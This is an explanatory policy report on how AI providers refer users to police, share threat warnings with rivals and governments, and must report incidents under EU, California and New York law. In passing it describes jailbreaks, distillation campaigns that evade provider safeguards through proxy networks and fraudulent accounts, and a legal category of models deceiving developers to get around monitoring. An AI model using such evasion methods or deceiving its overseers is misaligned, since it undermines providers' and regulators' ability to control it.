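It is also unclear what OpenAI means by "imminent". The word normally suggests hours or days, but the Tumbler Ridge attack came eight months after the ban. If OpenAI would refer that account today, it must either read the word quite loosely or have seen something in the chats that made an attack look close. Its descriptions of the old threshold also vary. The Standard quotes a company statement about a "credible *or* imminent plan", while O'Leary wrote "credible *and* imminent". A convincing plan for an attack next year would meet only the first wording.

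The test covers danger to other people. When users talk about harming themselves, ChatGPT is supposed to direct them to helplines and people they trust. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's may get a notification if the system and a human reviewer detect signs of acute distress, but they can't read the conversations.

O'Leary also promised Canada direct contacts between OpenAI and its police forces, better detection of banned users who return, and regular reassessment of the thresholds that the automated systems use. Reassessing the thresholds could matter more than the criteria for referral, because reviewers can refer only what those systems flag.

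### What 200 referrals can and cannot show

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Governments sent it 28 emergency requests for user data in the first half of the year, according to OpenAI. The company now seems to approach the police about possible violence far more often than it receives emergency requests, although the two figures cover different periods.

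OpenAI wrote that the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots. However, Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter, so nobody can tell how much difference the new criteria made. OpenAI did not say which countries or agencies received the referrals, how many concerned a threat to a particular person, or how many led to an arrest. It also did not say how many cases its reviewers considered and rejected, which would help to show how strict the test is.

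The most important figure OpenAI has not published is how many of the referrals were mistaken. What it has published is consistent with the police finding a real danger in 100 of 200 cases, or in only two. Most people would probably consider 100 a good result, even though another 100 innocent users had come under suspicion. If there were only two, the case for referral would depend on how serious those two were and how the police had treated the other 198 people.

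OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first should appear in early 2027 and cover the second half of 2026. It will include anonymised examples and data on the company's safeguards, but OpenAI has not committed to publishing referrals by country, their outcomes or its error rates. It may not know many of the outcomes, since police forces have no general duty to tell a company what happened after its tip.

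### Two referrals that led to arrests

To support its claim about violent plots, OpenAI linked to news reports of two cases. One was a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida. In the other, the authorities accused a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo of using ChatGPT for two months to discuss killing his son, who was eight, and attacking the police.

OpenAI passed information about the farmer to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. He spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order not to approach his son. He was therefore arrested on about 20 June, so OpenAI must have referred him before the quarter in which it counted more than 200 referrals.

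If the accusation is true, the referral may have saved a child's life. The farmer's lawyer denies that the farmer is guilty and objects that OpenAI gave investigators only what he typed, without ChatGPT's answers. Those answers could show whether he was writing a story, whether ChatGPT encouraged him, or whether he calmed down after it urged him to get help. They could also strengthen the case against him. The objection is serious because a court can't fairly judge a conversation from one side of it, and OpenAI would have had the other side when it made the referral.

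Anthropic also reports users to the police. A woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, allegedly told Claude that she planned to "shoot up" a nearby sheriff's office. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* that Anthropic's software flagged her chats, an employee read them, and the company judged the threat credible and told the local police. She is charged with making a written threat, a second-degree felony that carries up to 15 years in prison in Florida.

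The sheriff said she admitted to using Claude like a "diary". Florida's law covers written threats sent in a way that lets another person see them, so her case may depend on whether someone who types into a chatbot, perhaps without realising that company staff can read it, has sent a threat to anybody. Whether Anthropic was right to call is a separate question, because a company can reasonably fear an attack from words that turn out not to be a crime.

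### Should the law require a report?

A legal duty to report would take the decision away from a company that has its own interests to protect. A provider may hesitate to report because it has promised users privacy, or because a referral would reveal that someone had discussed an attack with its model. A common rule would also cover smaller providers that have no behavioural experts and may never have considered when to report. British Columbia's main complaint is that a private company's managers decided on their own whether to tell the RCMP.

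The existing duty to report child sexual abuse material would be a poor model for a duty to report threats of violence. A trained reviewer can usually recognise an abusive image from the image itself, but whether a violent message is a threat depends on what the writer intends. The same words might come from a novelist, a frightened patient or a killer. A company that faces a fine for staying silent and no penalty for a mistaken report will tend to report whenever it is unsure. NCMEC and the police already have trouble keeping up with reports about images, which are easier to assess.

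There is also no national body to sort reports of threats and pass them on. OpenAI's information about the farmer went through the FBI and a ministry before it reached the police in Espírito Santo. If a law increased the number of such reports without funding staff to handle them, urgent ones could go unread.

Lawmakers could answer some of these objections with a narrow duty to report that applied only after a trained reviewer had judged a danger credible, and that protected companies whose reviewers decided in good faith. But any duty that depends on what a company knows gives it a reason to review fewer conversations or move more customers to zero data retention. Lawmakers could prevent this by requiring providers to search, but that would make the state responsible for monitoring private conversations. It might also hinder prosecutions in the United States, where judges can treat a company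 that searches on the government's orders as an agent of the government and exclude what it finds.

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires a hosting service that suspects a crime threatening someone's life or safety to tell the authorities promptly. Lawmakers designed the rule for services that store what users post, such as social networks, and it is less clear how far it covers a private conversation with a model.

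Canada may go further with Bill C-34, which would create a Digital Safety Act and a Digital Safety Commission. In June 2026, Global News' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* described a federal bill, apparently the same one, that included measures to make chatbots less likely to produce harmful content and protocols for crises involving self-harm, suicide or violence. Such a protocol could mean showing a helpline number or handing the conversation to a trained person, so a provider might comply fully without reporting someone like the Tumbler Ridge shooter to the police. Safety advocates welcomed the bill but wanted it to do more.

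C-34 was still before Parliament on 19 October, when the government tabled its assessment of how the bill affects constitutional rights. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) lists freedom of expression and protection from unreasonable search among the main rights involved. A rule requiring companies to give private conversations to the police without a warrant could be challenged as an unreasonable search. The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026) reports that British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, is asking the federal government to amend the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI.

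### The comparison with therapists

Supporters of a duty to report can point to therapists, who in many US states must act when a patient threatens to kill someone. The rule comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which California's supreme court ruled that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient is seriously dangerous must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. In 1969, a Berkeley student had told his psychologist that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff, and he killed her about two months later.

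If therapists must sometimes break a confidence, it seems odd to ask less of a technology company, which has no comparable professional duty to keep secrets. Unlike a phone company, which doesn't listen to its customers' calls, OpenAI had also had reviewers read the shooter's chats, and they considered them bad enough to justify a ban.

A therapist has met the patient and can ask what they meant. A reviewer at an AI company with hundreds of millions of users reads a stranger's words, often without knowing the person's age, history or state of mind. Therapists can also respond in ways a company cannot, such as arranging another appointment or seeking a place in hospital.

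The comparison with therapists also supports a narrower duty than many people might expect. In California, therapists are now liable only if a patient has made a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. OpenAI's voluntary test is broader because it does not require a target. A rule copied from California's law on therapists would not have required OpenAI to report the Tumbler Ridge chats of June 2025 unless they pointed to particular people.

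The Tarasoff case also shows the limits of a duty to report to the police, which would protect people only as well as the police assessed each report. The psychologist told the campus police, who questioned the student, found him rational and let him go, but nobody told Tarasoff or her family.

### Innocent users

Real plots are so rare that even an accurate filter will mostly flag people who mean no harm. Human reviewers catch many of these mistakes, but not all. A mistaken referral does much more harm than a mistaken ban, which the user can appeal, because it can send armed police to the user's home before they have a chance to contest it.

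Some innocent people are more likely than others to alarm a reviewer. Crime writers describe murders in detail, and teenagers boast. Some people with obsessive-compulsive disorder have violent thoughts that horrify them, and may repeatedly ask a chatbot whether they are dangerous. A reviewer could also identify the wrong person if several people share an account or someone has stolen a password. In a country where the police mistreat suspects or punish dissent, even a well-founded referral could expose someone to abuse.

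The argument for referral is that a tip does not establish guilt but lets the police check whether a person owns guns, has a history of violence or has frightened a neighbour, none of which the provider can see. People can also be harmed while a provider waits for certainty, as in Tumbler Ridge. This argument is convincing where officers treat a tip as a reason to make enquiries, but weaker where they treat a company's judgement that a threat is "credible" as evidence in itself, since the reviewer may have based it on a few pages of text.

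A provider can reduce the danger by sending the whole relevant exchange, including the model's answers, and by explaining what worried its reviewers and what they did not know. This shows the police more of the user's conversation, but for somebody already under suspicion, missing context may do more harm than the loss of privacy.

### Will people stop confiding?

BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* says the case raises "thorny questions" about how to protect both public safety and people's privacy from companies and governments. Privacy can also serve safety. People tell chatbots things they would be ashamed or afraid to tell another person. If people with violent thoughts expect the police to hear what they type, they may keep quiet, and the model then cannot calm them or point them to help.

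Some evidence suggests a similar effect in therapy. In 2014, the economist Griffin Edwards compared US states that introduced a mandatory duty to warn at different times, and found that these laws were associated with about 5% more homicides. Edwards suggested that some dangerous patients had avoided treatment, or that therapists had avoided them. One study of state laws can't rule out other causes. It is also weak evidence about chatbots unless talking to a model reduces violence, as therapy may do. The *Mother Jones* account of ChatGPT's conversations with the Tumbler Ridge shooter gives reason to doubt that it always does.

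When people decide what to type, they don't know how rarely OpenAI refers users. It made a little over 200 referrals in three months, among hundreds of millions of users, and could argue that this should not frighten anyone who is merely angry or upset. But people are more likely to remember a headline about a woman arrested for what she wrote in her "diary". If a provider explained clearly who might read a conversation and what would make it call the police, users could at least judge the risk for themselves. However, someone planning an attack could use the same explanation to stay below the threshold, or switch to an open-weight model that nobody monitors.

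Providers can also intervene without involving the police. In April, OpenAI announced a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact, whom the company can notify if the user seems to need support. It is also working on ways for ChatGPT to end a conversation when someone keeps returning to seriously hurting another person, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). Such measures harm an innocent user much less than a police visit would, so a company can use them on weaker evidence. But they depend on the user's cooperation. A person who intends to kill is unlikely to name a contact who would try to stop them, and can open another chatbot if the first ends the conversation.

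## How do providers and governments warn each other and the public?

A police referral usually concerns one person who may be dangerous. Providers and governments also warn each other, and sometimes the public, about groups and methods that threaten many organisations. Nearly all of these warnings are voluntary, and many are confidential.

### What they exchange

The simplest warning is a list of indicators of compromise, such as web domains used in an attack. Any organisation can use the list, even if it knows nothing about AI, but it can go out of date quickly because an attacker can register a new domain in minutes.

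Account patterns are the ways offenders sign up, pay and connect. For example, a group might use disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards, and reach a model through one network of proxies, computers that hide where traffic comes from. Another AI company can look for the same pattern among its own accounts, but if the pattern were published, the offenders would learn what to change.

Companies also exchange methods, such as new jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards). A company that receives one can test it on its own model and fix the weakness. Governments and the public have no user accounts to search, so a finished assessment is more useful to them, covering who is behind an operation, what they want and how confident the investigators are.

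Anthropic shared different information about the network of fake dating apps with different recipients. It published web domains and a network address that the operators controlled. It told Apple and Google who was behind the store listings and how the apps hid features from reviewers. It also told other AI companies that the operators had used their models to edit photographs and suggest replies. Those companies might not have recognised a fraud from such ordinary requests.

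Governments and providers know different things. Anthropic argues that providers see threats in their users' conversations that governments can't. Governments can intercept communications, seize computers and compare reports from many victims. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on protecting models from tampering, proposes that agencies give companies profiles of attackers, unpublished software flaws and alerts about current operations, and that companies give agencies incident reports, new methods of attack and early signs of coordinated campaigns.

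### Who may see a warning

Senders often use the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) to mark how widely recipients may share a warning. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which leads the defence of US civilian networks, uses these markings in its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025).

| Marking | Who may see the warning |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who receive it |
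| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need it |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, plus clients of the organisation who need it |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider professional community, but not the public |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) is a convention, so ignoring a marking isn't in itself a crime, though someone who does may stop receiving warnings. A strict marking can make a warning hard to use. For example, a company's head of security who hears about an attacker under TLP:RED can't pass the details to the engineers who would find and close the attacker's accounts.

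Secret government intelligence is subject to much stricter rules, which the law enforces. Companies generally need staff with security clearances to receive it.

### The Frontier Model Forum

AI companies' main shared channel is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit. Meserole (2026), its executive director, told a US congressional subcommittee in June that it had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All the members had signed an information-sharing agreement by March 2025, when the Forum announced it in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

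The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- Weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks.
- Threats to models, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to them or manipulate them. Members can share information about suspects and technical indicators.
- Capabilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping someone build a biological weapon.

Much everyday misuse doesn't fit any of these. A dating fraudster who pays for accounts at three companies and asks only for friendly letters has not attacked a model or revealed a dangerous capability. The companies can still warn each other about the fraudster, but probably only outside the agreement. The agreement's scope is narrow so that specialists receive information they can act on and keep taking part, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI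 Risks* (2026).

Members may use information they receive only for nine listed purposes, all related to safety or security. If OpenAI told Google about a dangerous capability, Google could test its own models for the same capability but could not use the information to build a more capable product.

The Forum calls the agreement voluntary and has not described any duty to share a particular finding. The full text is not public, as a commenter pointed out in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, so outsiders can't tell whether or how the Forum enforces it.

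In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum reported in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* that its members had shared collections of jailbreaks, improved safety procedures and information about security weaknesses. The Forum had used some of this material to write guidance and build test data for biology and hacking requests that could have a good or a harmful purpose. It had also arranged for researchers at other members to hear about jailbreaks that Anthropic published and OpenAI's threat reports.

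By May, the Forum had credited the exchange with concrete security improvements at member companies, but it has not published the number of warnings, how quickly members acted on them, or an example of an attack that a warning stopped. It has good reason to keep jailbreaks secret, but a yearly count of warnings would not help an attacker much.

The agreement also leaves out some important developers, including xAI, which makes the Grok models. In February, the Forum planned to try sharing information with non-member AI companies, and in May it was still working on this.

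### US government channels

CISA's playbook, published in January 2025, explains how companies can tell the agency about weaknesses in AI systems and cyber incidents involving those systems. It is for partners in the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a CISA programme that brings companies together with US and foreign agencies. CISA (2025) describes the process as voluntary and asks partners to include it in their own incident response plans. The playbook also describes what CISA does with the information it receives.

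CISA has held exercises in which companies, US agencies and foreign participants worked through an invented attack involving AI. One aim, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise*, was to find out what information each group needed from the others. CISA does not appear to have published the number of real warnings received through the playbook, so it is hard to tell whether companies use it.

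The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also called for an information sharing and analysis centre for AI, or AI-ISAC. An ISAC is a membership body through which companies in one industry exchange warnings in confidence. Banks, hospitals and water companies already have them. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the plan gave the job to the Department of Homeland Security, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the Office of the National Cyber Director.

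The centre was still at an early stage in February 2026, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, described a "pre-decisional memo" containing several options and did not know of a launch date. He also wanted to avoid duplicating what companies already did for themselves. At that point the centre had no members or rules and could not relay warnings.

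The name could cause confusion because a separate organisation that also calls itself the AI-ISAC launched in October 2025, according to AI-ISAC's *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches* (2025).

IT-ISAC, the technology industry's own centre, argues in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* that the government should use existing bodies rather than create a new centre. This makes sense for a bank that needs to hear about AI-written phishing emails, since it can get that warning from the financial centre it already knows, but less sense for AI developers, who need to compare account patterns and attacks on their models. Banerjee and Aarne criticise the White House plan for focusing on industries that use AI. They would include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, along with the companies that run their data centres and four US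 security and intelligence bodies.

CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute mainly exchange information about models rather than users. AI companies voluntarily give the institutes access to their models. The institutes test the models and report weaknesses back, which can prevent misuse but doesn't identify the people responsible for it. In September 2025, OpenAI described two flaws that CAISI had found in ChatGPT agent, which together could have let an attacker take control of a user's session. OpenAI fixed them within one working day. The UK institute had sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse.

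### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, governments and AI companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security at a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron of France. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments, ten companies and four civil society organisations as signatories, and noted that others could still join. The next day, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, omitting Sakana AI.

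Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI appear on both lists. The United States, China, Google and Meta appear on neither, although the US treasury secretary took part in the discussions (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

The signatories committed to "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems" and called rapid alerts essential. They want to classify incidents the same way and share timely information about serious cyber incidents, losses of control over AI and early signs of serious harm. Companies and governments could send these warnings to each other.

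The Call's detailed wording commits the signatories to much less. They "recognize the value" of strengthening existing arrangements and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". They did not set a deadline for sending an alert, define how serious an event must be to warrant one, or choose a body to receive it. Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the Call is too weak.

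Unlike the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, the Call brings companies and several governments into one arrangement. But there is no public record of an alert sent under the Call, and without Google or the US government, an alert would not reach many of the organisations that might need it.

### Government advisories

Cybersecurity agencies and police forces issue public advisories, often jointly. A cybersecurity advisory may name the attackers, describe their methods, list indicators of compromise and recommend defences. For example, in an August 2025 joint advisory on Chinese state hackers, CISA and its partners urged organisations to fix software flaws that attackers were known to exploit, collect their logs in one place and search for signs of a break-in. Agencies use much the same form for AI misuse, though that advisory was not about AI.

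In December 2024, the FBI warned that criminals were using AI to write convincing messages, forge identity documents and imitate relatives' voices. It advised families to agree on a secret word that would show a caller was genuine. To help organisations plan their defences, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published an assessment in May 2025 of how AI would affect cyberattacks up to 2027. The centre judged that AI would almost certainly make parts of hacking more effective and efficient.

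Agencies can't normally see misuse on a provider's servers, so they rely on victims' complaints, seized computers, intercepted communications, and tips from providers and foreign agencies. An agency might not say which sources it used, because that could expose an informant or tell offenders how it found them.

### Distillation, from company logs to a joint advisory

In distillation, developers train a weaker "student" model to imitate a stronger "teacher" model's answers to many questions. The technique is ordinary when they have permission to use the teacher. Anthropic calls it illicit when a company does it secretly, without authorisation and on an industrial scale, usually through fraudulent accounts.

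Providers have a commercial reason to stop rivals from copying their models, and Anthropic also gives a safety reason. In its own research, it found that distilled models, which are trained on another model's outputs, could gain dangerous capabilities in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contained little about those subjects. The original model's safeguards did not carry over to the distilled model.

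OpenAI had been raising the problem since early 2025. In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said they had been victims, according to Lawfare. Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and Google cited an attack that used 100,000 queries. In April, the three companies began sharing their detection methods through the Frontier Model Forum, according to *Frontier Model Forum: AI Geopolitical Risk Just Got Real*, which summarizes Bloomberg's reporting.

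In a memo later that month, the White House accused foreign organisations, mainly in China, of running "industrial-scale" campaigns to copy American models. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the official who wrote the memo, argued that companies relying on distillation might struggle as US firms got better at stopping it. According to ASIS International, the government planned to tell US companies about such campaigns and help them coordinate.

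In the public advisory that followed on 8 September, the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and the FBI (2026) named six Chinese companies. They accused the companies of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

Anthropic published its own findings two days later. The two lists of companies overlap but do not match:

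| Company | Exchanges with Claude that Anthropic counted | Period in 2026 | Named in the advisory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | Yes |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July | Yes |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Yes |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | Yes |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | No |
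| MiniMax | No total given | – | Yes |
| SenseTime | No total given | – | No |
| StepFun | Not among Anthropic's cases | – | Yes |

These totals cover periods of different lengths. DeepSeek's averages about 860,000 exchanges a day, more than three times Moonshot's average, even though Moonshot's total is larger.

Anthropic attributes the 151 million exchanges to operators affiliated with Alibaba. At its peak, the campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, roughly 850 per account. A programmer who leaves an AI agent working all day could produce as much traffic from one account, so volume alone would be weak evidence. A better clue was that the operators added an instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering. They then used the reasoning to train Alibaba's Qwen models.

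To find such campaigns, Anthropic looks for signs that accounts belong to the same proxy network. It tries to identify the organisation behind them so that it can act against all the accounts together. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts in the Alibaba campaign, the operators quickly moved to another. Some accounts in the second group also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which shows how hard it can be to tell a proxy network's customers apart. Anthropic has high confidence in its attribution but did not explain in detail how it connected the accounts to Alibaba.

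A single provider sees only part of such a campaign. Zhipu's staff gave up trying to copy Fable's hacking abilities and switched to an older Claude model and another US company's leading model, because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. The three agencies also found that Chinese companies deliberately spread their requests across several providers. The agencies recommended that US companies share intelligence with each other, with cloud companies and with services that resell access to models.

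They also advised companies to watch for unusual accounts and to subtly alter answers to suspected distillers so that they are less useful for training. Altering answers could harm innocent customers, who may never find out that their answers have become worse and so, unlike banned customers, may not know to appeal.

The agencies named the models and skills that DeepSeek and Moonshot had allegedly copied, but cited no evidence for those lists. Some of the dates for DeepSeek can't be right as written. The agencies claimed that it used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September of that year. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models.

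Such an error does not show that the whole accusation is wrong. Anthropic's findings support the case against five of the six companies. However, Anthropic shares intelligence with the authorities, so the agencies may have relied partly on its data, and the two accounts may not be independent.

The agencies also described distillation as the core of the Chinese companies' AI strategy. Claims like this can influence policy before anyone has tested them. An observer quoted in ASIS International's article on the April memo thought that beliefs about China's AI rise were shaping how Washington viewed the competition, "whether fully substantiated or not".

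The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate and useful technique, but object that the Chinese companies broke the providers' terms of use and evaded their restrictions. Anthropic adds that the proxy services these companies used relied on false identities, stolen payment cards and stolen API keys.

The agencies marked the advisory TLP:CLEAR, so anyone could share it. WaterISAC (2026), the US water industry's information-sharing centre, posted a summary within two days. Advisories can reach other industries quickly, but few water companies have AI models that others would want to copy, and members may stop reading a centre's alerts if it forwards everything.

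### What holds sharing back

Competition law makes companies cautious about sharing information, because rivals that exchange information about their customers and then turn the same people away may look like they are running an illegal boycott. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts US companies from these rules when they exchange cyber threat indicators, such as the details of an attacker's methods. Banerjee and Aarne warn that similar protections may not cover attacks specific to AI, such as data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful examples in a model's training data. They want the Department of Homeland Security to create an explicit safe harbour for companies that share information about such attacks. A promise from the department might reassure companies, but protecting them from private lawsuits would probably require a new law.

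Companies also worry about liability, because a warning can show that they knew about a danger. As the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits show, much can depend on what a company knew and when. The 2015 Act bars the government from releasing shared indicators under freedom of information law or using them to take regulatory action against the company that sent them. But Congress let the Act lapse for about six weeks in autumn 2025, which left companies unsure of their protection.

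The Department of Homeland Security has since created a council called ANCHOR-CI, where companies that run critical infrastructure can discuss threats with the government. Its charter omits the liability protections its predecessor offered. Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's chief security officer, said the government must deal with the legal risks that stop companies from discussing sensitive incidents, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*.

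Account patterns can contain personal data, such as email addresses and payment details. Companies can remove names and share only what others need to recognise an offender, but the remaining data may still identify someone. An investigation can also expose people who have never used the provider's service. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude. Anthropic therefore received confidential company documents and working passwords from people who thought they were using a Chinese model. A provider has to remove these people's information as well before it warns others about such a case.

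Secrecy limits what governments can share. Intelligence agencies may know that a foreign service is targeting an AI company but be unable to explain how they know. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) recommends that governments share classified threat intelligence with AI companies. The paper drew on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and experts, who ranked better sharing of threats and incidents second in importance among AI security priorities, behind a national strategy to deter attacks on AI. Several of its authors work for companies that sell AI security services, though this recommendation would benefit them less directly than others in the paper, such as more security testing.

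A company that shares its findings also pays for an investigation that helps its rivals, and it may have to admit a weakness in its own product. Every company would be better off if they all shared, but each can save money by waiting for others to investigate. The Frontier Model Forum's limits on how members use information make sharing less risky, but they don't stop a member from receiving more information than it shares.

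The Forum also recommends that governments ensure that participating in a sharing group does not trigger a legal duty to report, because companies would otherwise share less. The concern is reasonable, but the recommendation also suits the Forum's members. Under a badly drafted exemption, a company could tell competitors about a serious incident without telling the regulator. Lawmakers could avoid this by tying the duty to the incident itself, whether or not the company had discussed it with anyone.

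Even a warning that reaches the right people may have only a brief effect. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a covert service for life-science researchers and worked with partners to take down the service's proxy networks. It also shared its findings with other AI companies and governments, but the operator regained access to Claude within days.

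## What must be reported by law, to whom and how fast?

A provider that finds misuse can usually decide whether to tell anyone. The main exceptions in Europe and the United States are the US duty to report child sexual abuse material and three laws aimed at the developers of the most capable models: the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. These three laws can require a provider to report misuse, but only if it leads to certain serious kinds of harm.

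### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to track, document and report serious incidents, along with possible ways to correct them, "without undue delay" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*). Reports go to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, and to national authorities where appropriate. A model has systemic risk if it is capable and widespread enough to cause large-scale harm in the EU. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

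The European Commission's online edition of the Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to any of these harms:

- A death, or serious damage to somebody's health.
- Disruption of critical infrastructure that is both serious and irreversible.
- An infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights.
- Serious harm to property or the environment.

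Misuse can qualify as a serious incident. *Recital 115*, one of the explanatory notes at the start of the Act, refers to serious incidents caused by the "development or use" of a model, and use includes criminal use. The definition also covers incidents that lead to harm "indirectly", as misuse does, because a person always stands between the model and the harm. How broadly that word applies is not settled. The European Commission (2025) drafted guidance on serious incidents for makers of high-risk AI systems, who have a separate reporting duty under Article 73, but the draft expressly excludes Article 55.

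The Act sets no number of days for reports under Article 55. The Code of Practice for general-purpose models does. The Code is voluntary, but most of the relevant providers have signed it and use it to show that they comply. The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives these deadlines:

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
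| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's parameters | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The time limit for reporting starts when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model contributed to the harm is enough. The first report covers what happened, who was harmed, which model was involved, what evidence exists and what the provider has done about it. An analysis of the cause can follow. The provider must update the report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and file a final report within 60 days after that.

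Signatories also agree to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. A provider rarely sees the harm that follows a conversation, so it needs these outside sources. But a provider that learns of a death from a newspaper two months later may already have deleted the conversation. The Code requires signatories to keep their incident documentation for at least five years, which does not help if the provider deleted the text before anyone knew of the incident.

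On 4 November 2025, the Commission published a form for these reports, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). Its fields follow the Code. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to file. The law firm also points out that the form has no clear field for marking a report as initial, intermediate or final.

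Missing one of the Code's deadlines does not automatically break the law, and providers that have not signed the Code can show compliance in other ways. But the European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentional or negligent violations. The duty to report began in August 2025, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes technical talks with companies as the "first tool of choice". If these fail, the AI Office can demand information, order a provider to reduce a risk, or have a model withdrawn from the market.

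### California

The California State Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to "frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. They must report four kinds of critical safety incident:

- **Theft or tampering.** Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's parameters, changes them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
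- **Catastrophic harm.** A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
- **Loss of control.** Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- **Deception by the model.** A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour do not count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; escaping the control of its developer or user; or acting "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a cyberattack or in what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft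 if a human did it. A fall in a company's share price does not count as a loss of property.

Developers have 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must instead tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report can be short and covers the date, a plain description of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. Members of the public can file reports too.

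The reports are exempt from California's public-records law, but the state can share them with the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary with anonymised, combined information.

California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation for failing to report, depending on severity, but only if the developer's annual revenue exceeds $500 million. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but do not face this fine. The sum is small even for large developers. In the EU, a company with $20 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to about $600 million.

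### New York

New York's governor signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and the final version, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), in March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Sidhu and colleagues explain that the first version tied incidents to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or $1 billion in damage. The final version instead uses California's four kinds of incident.

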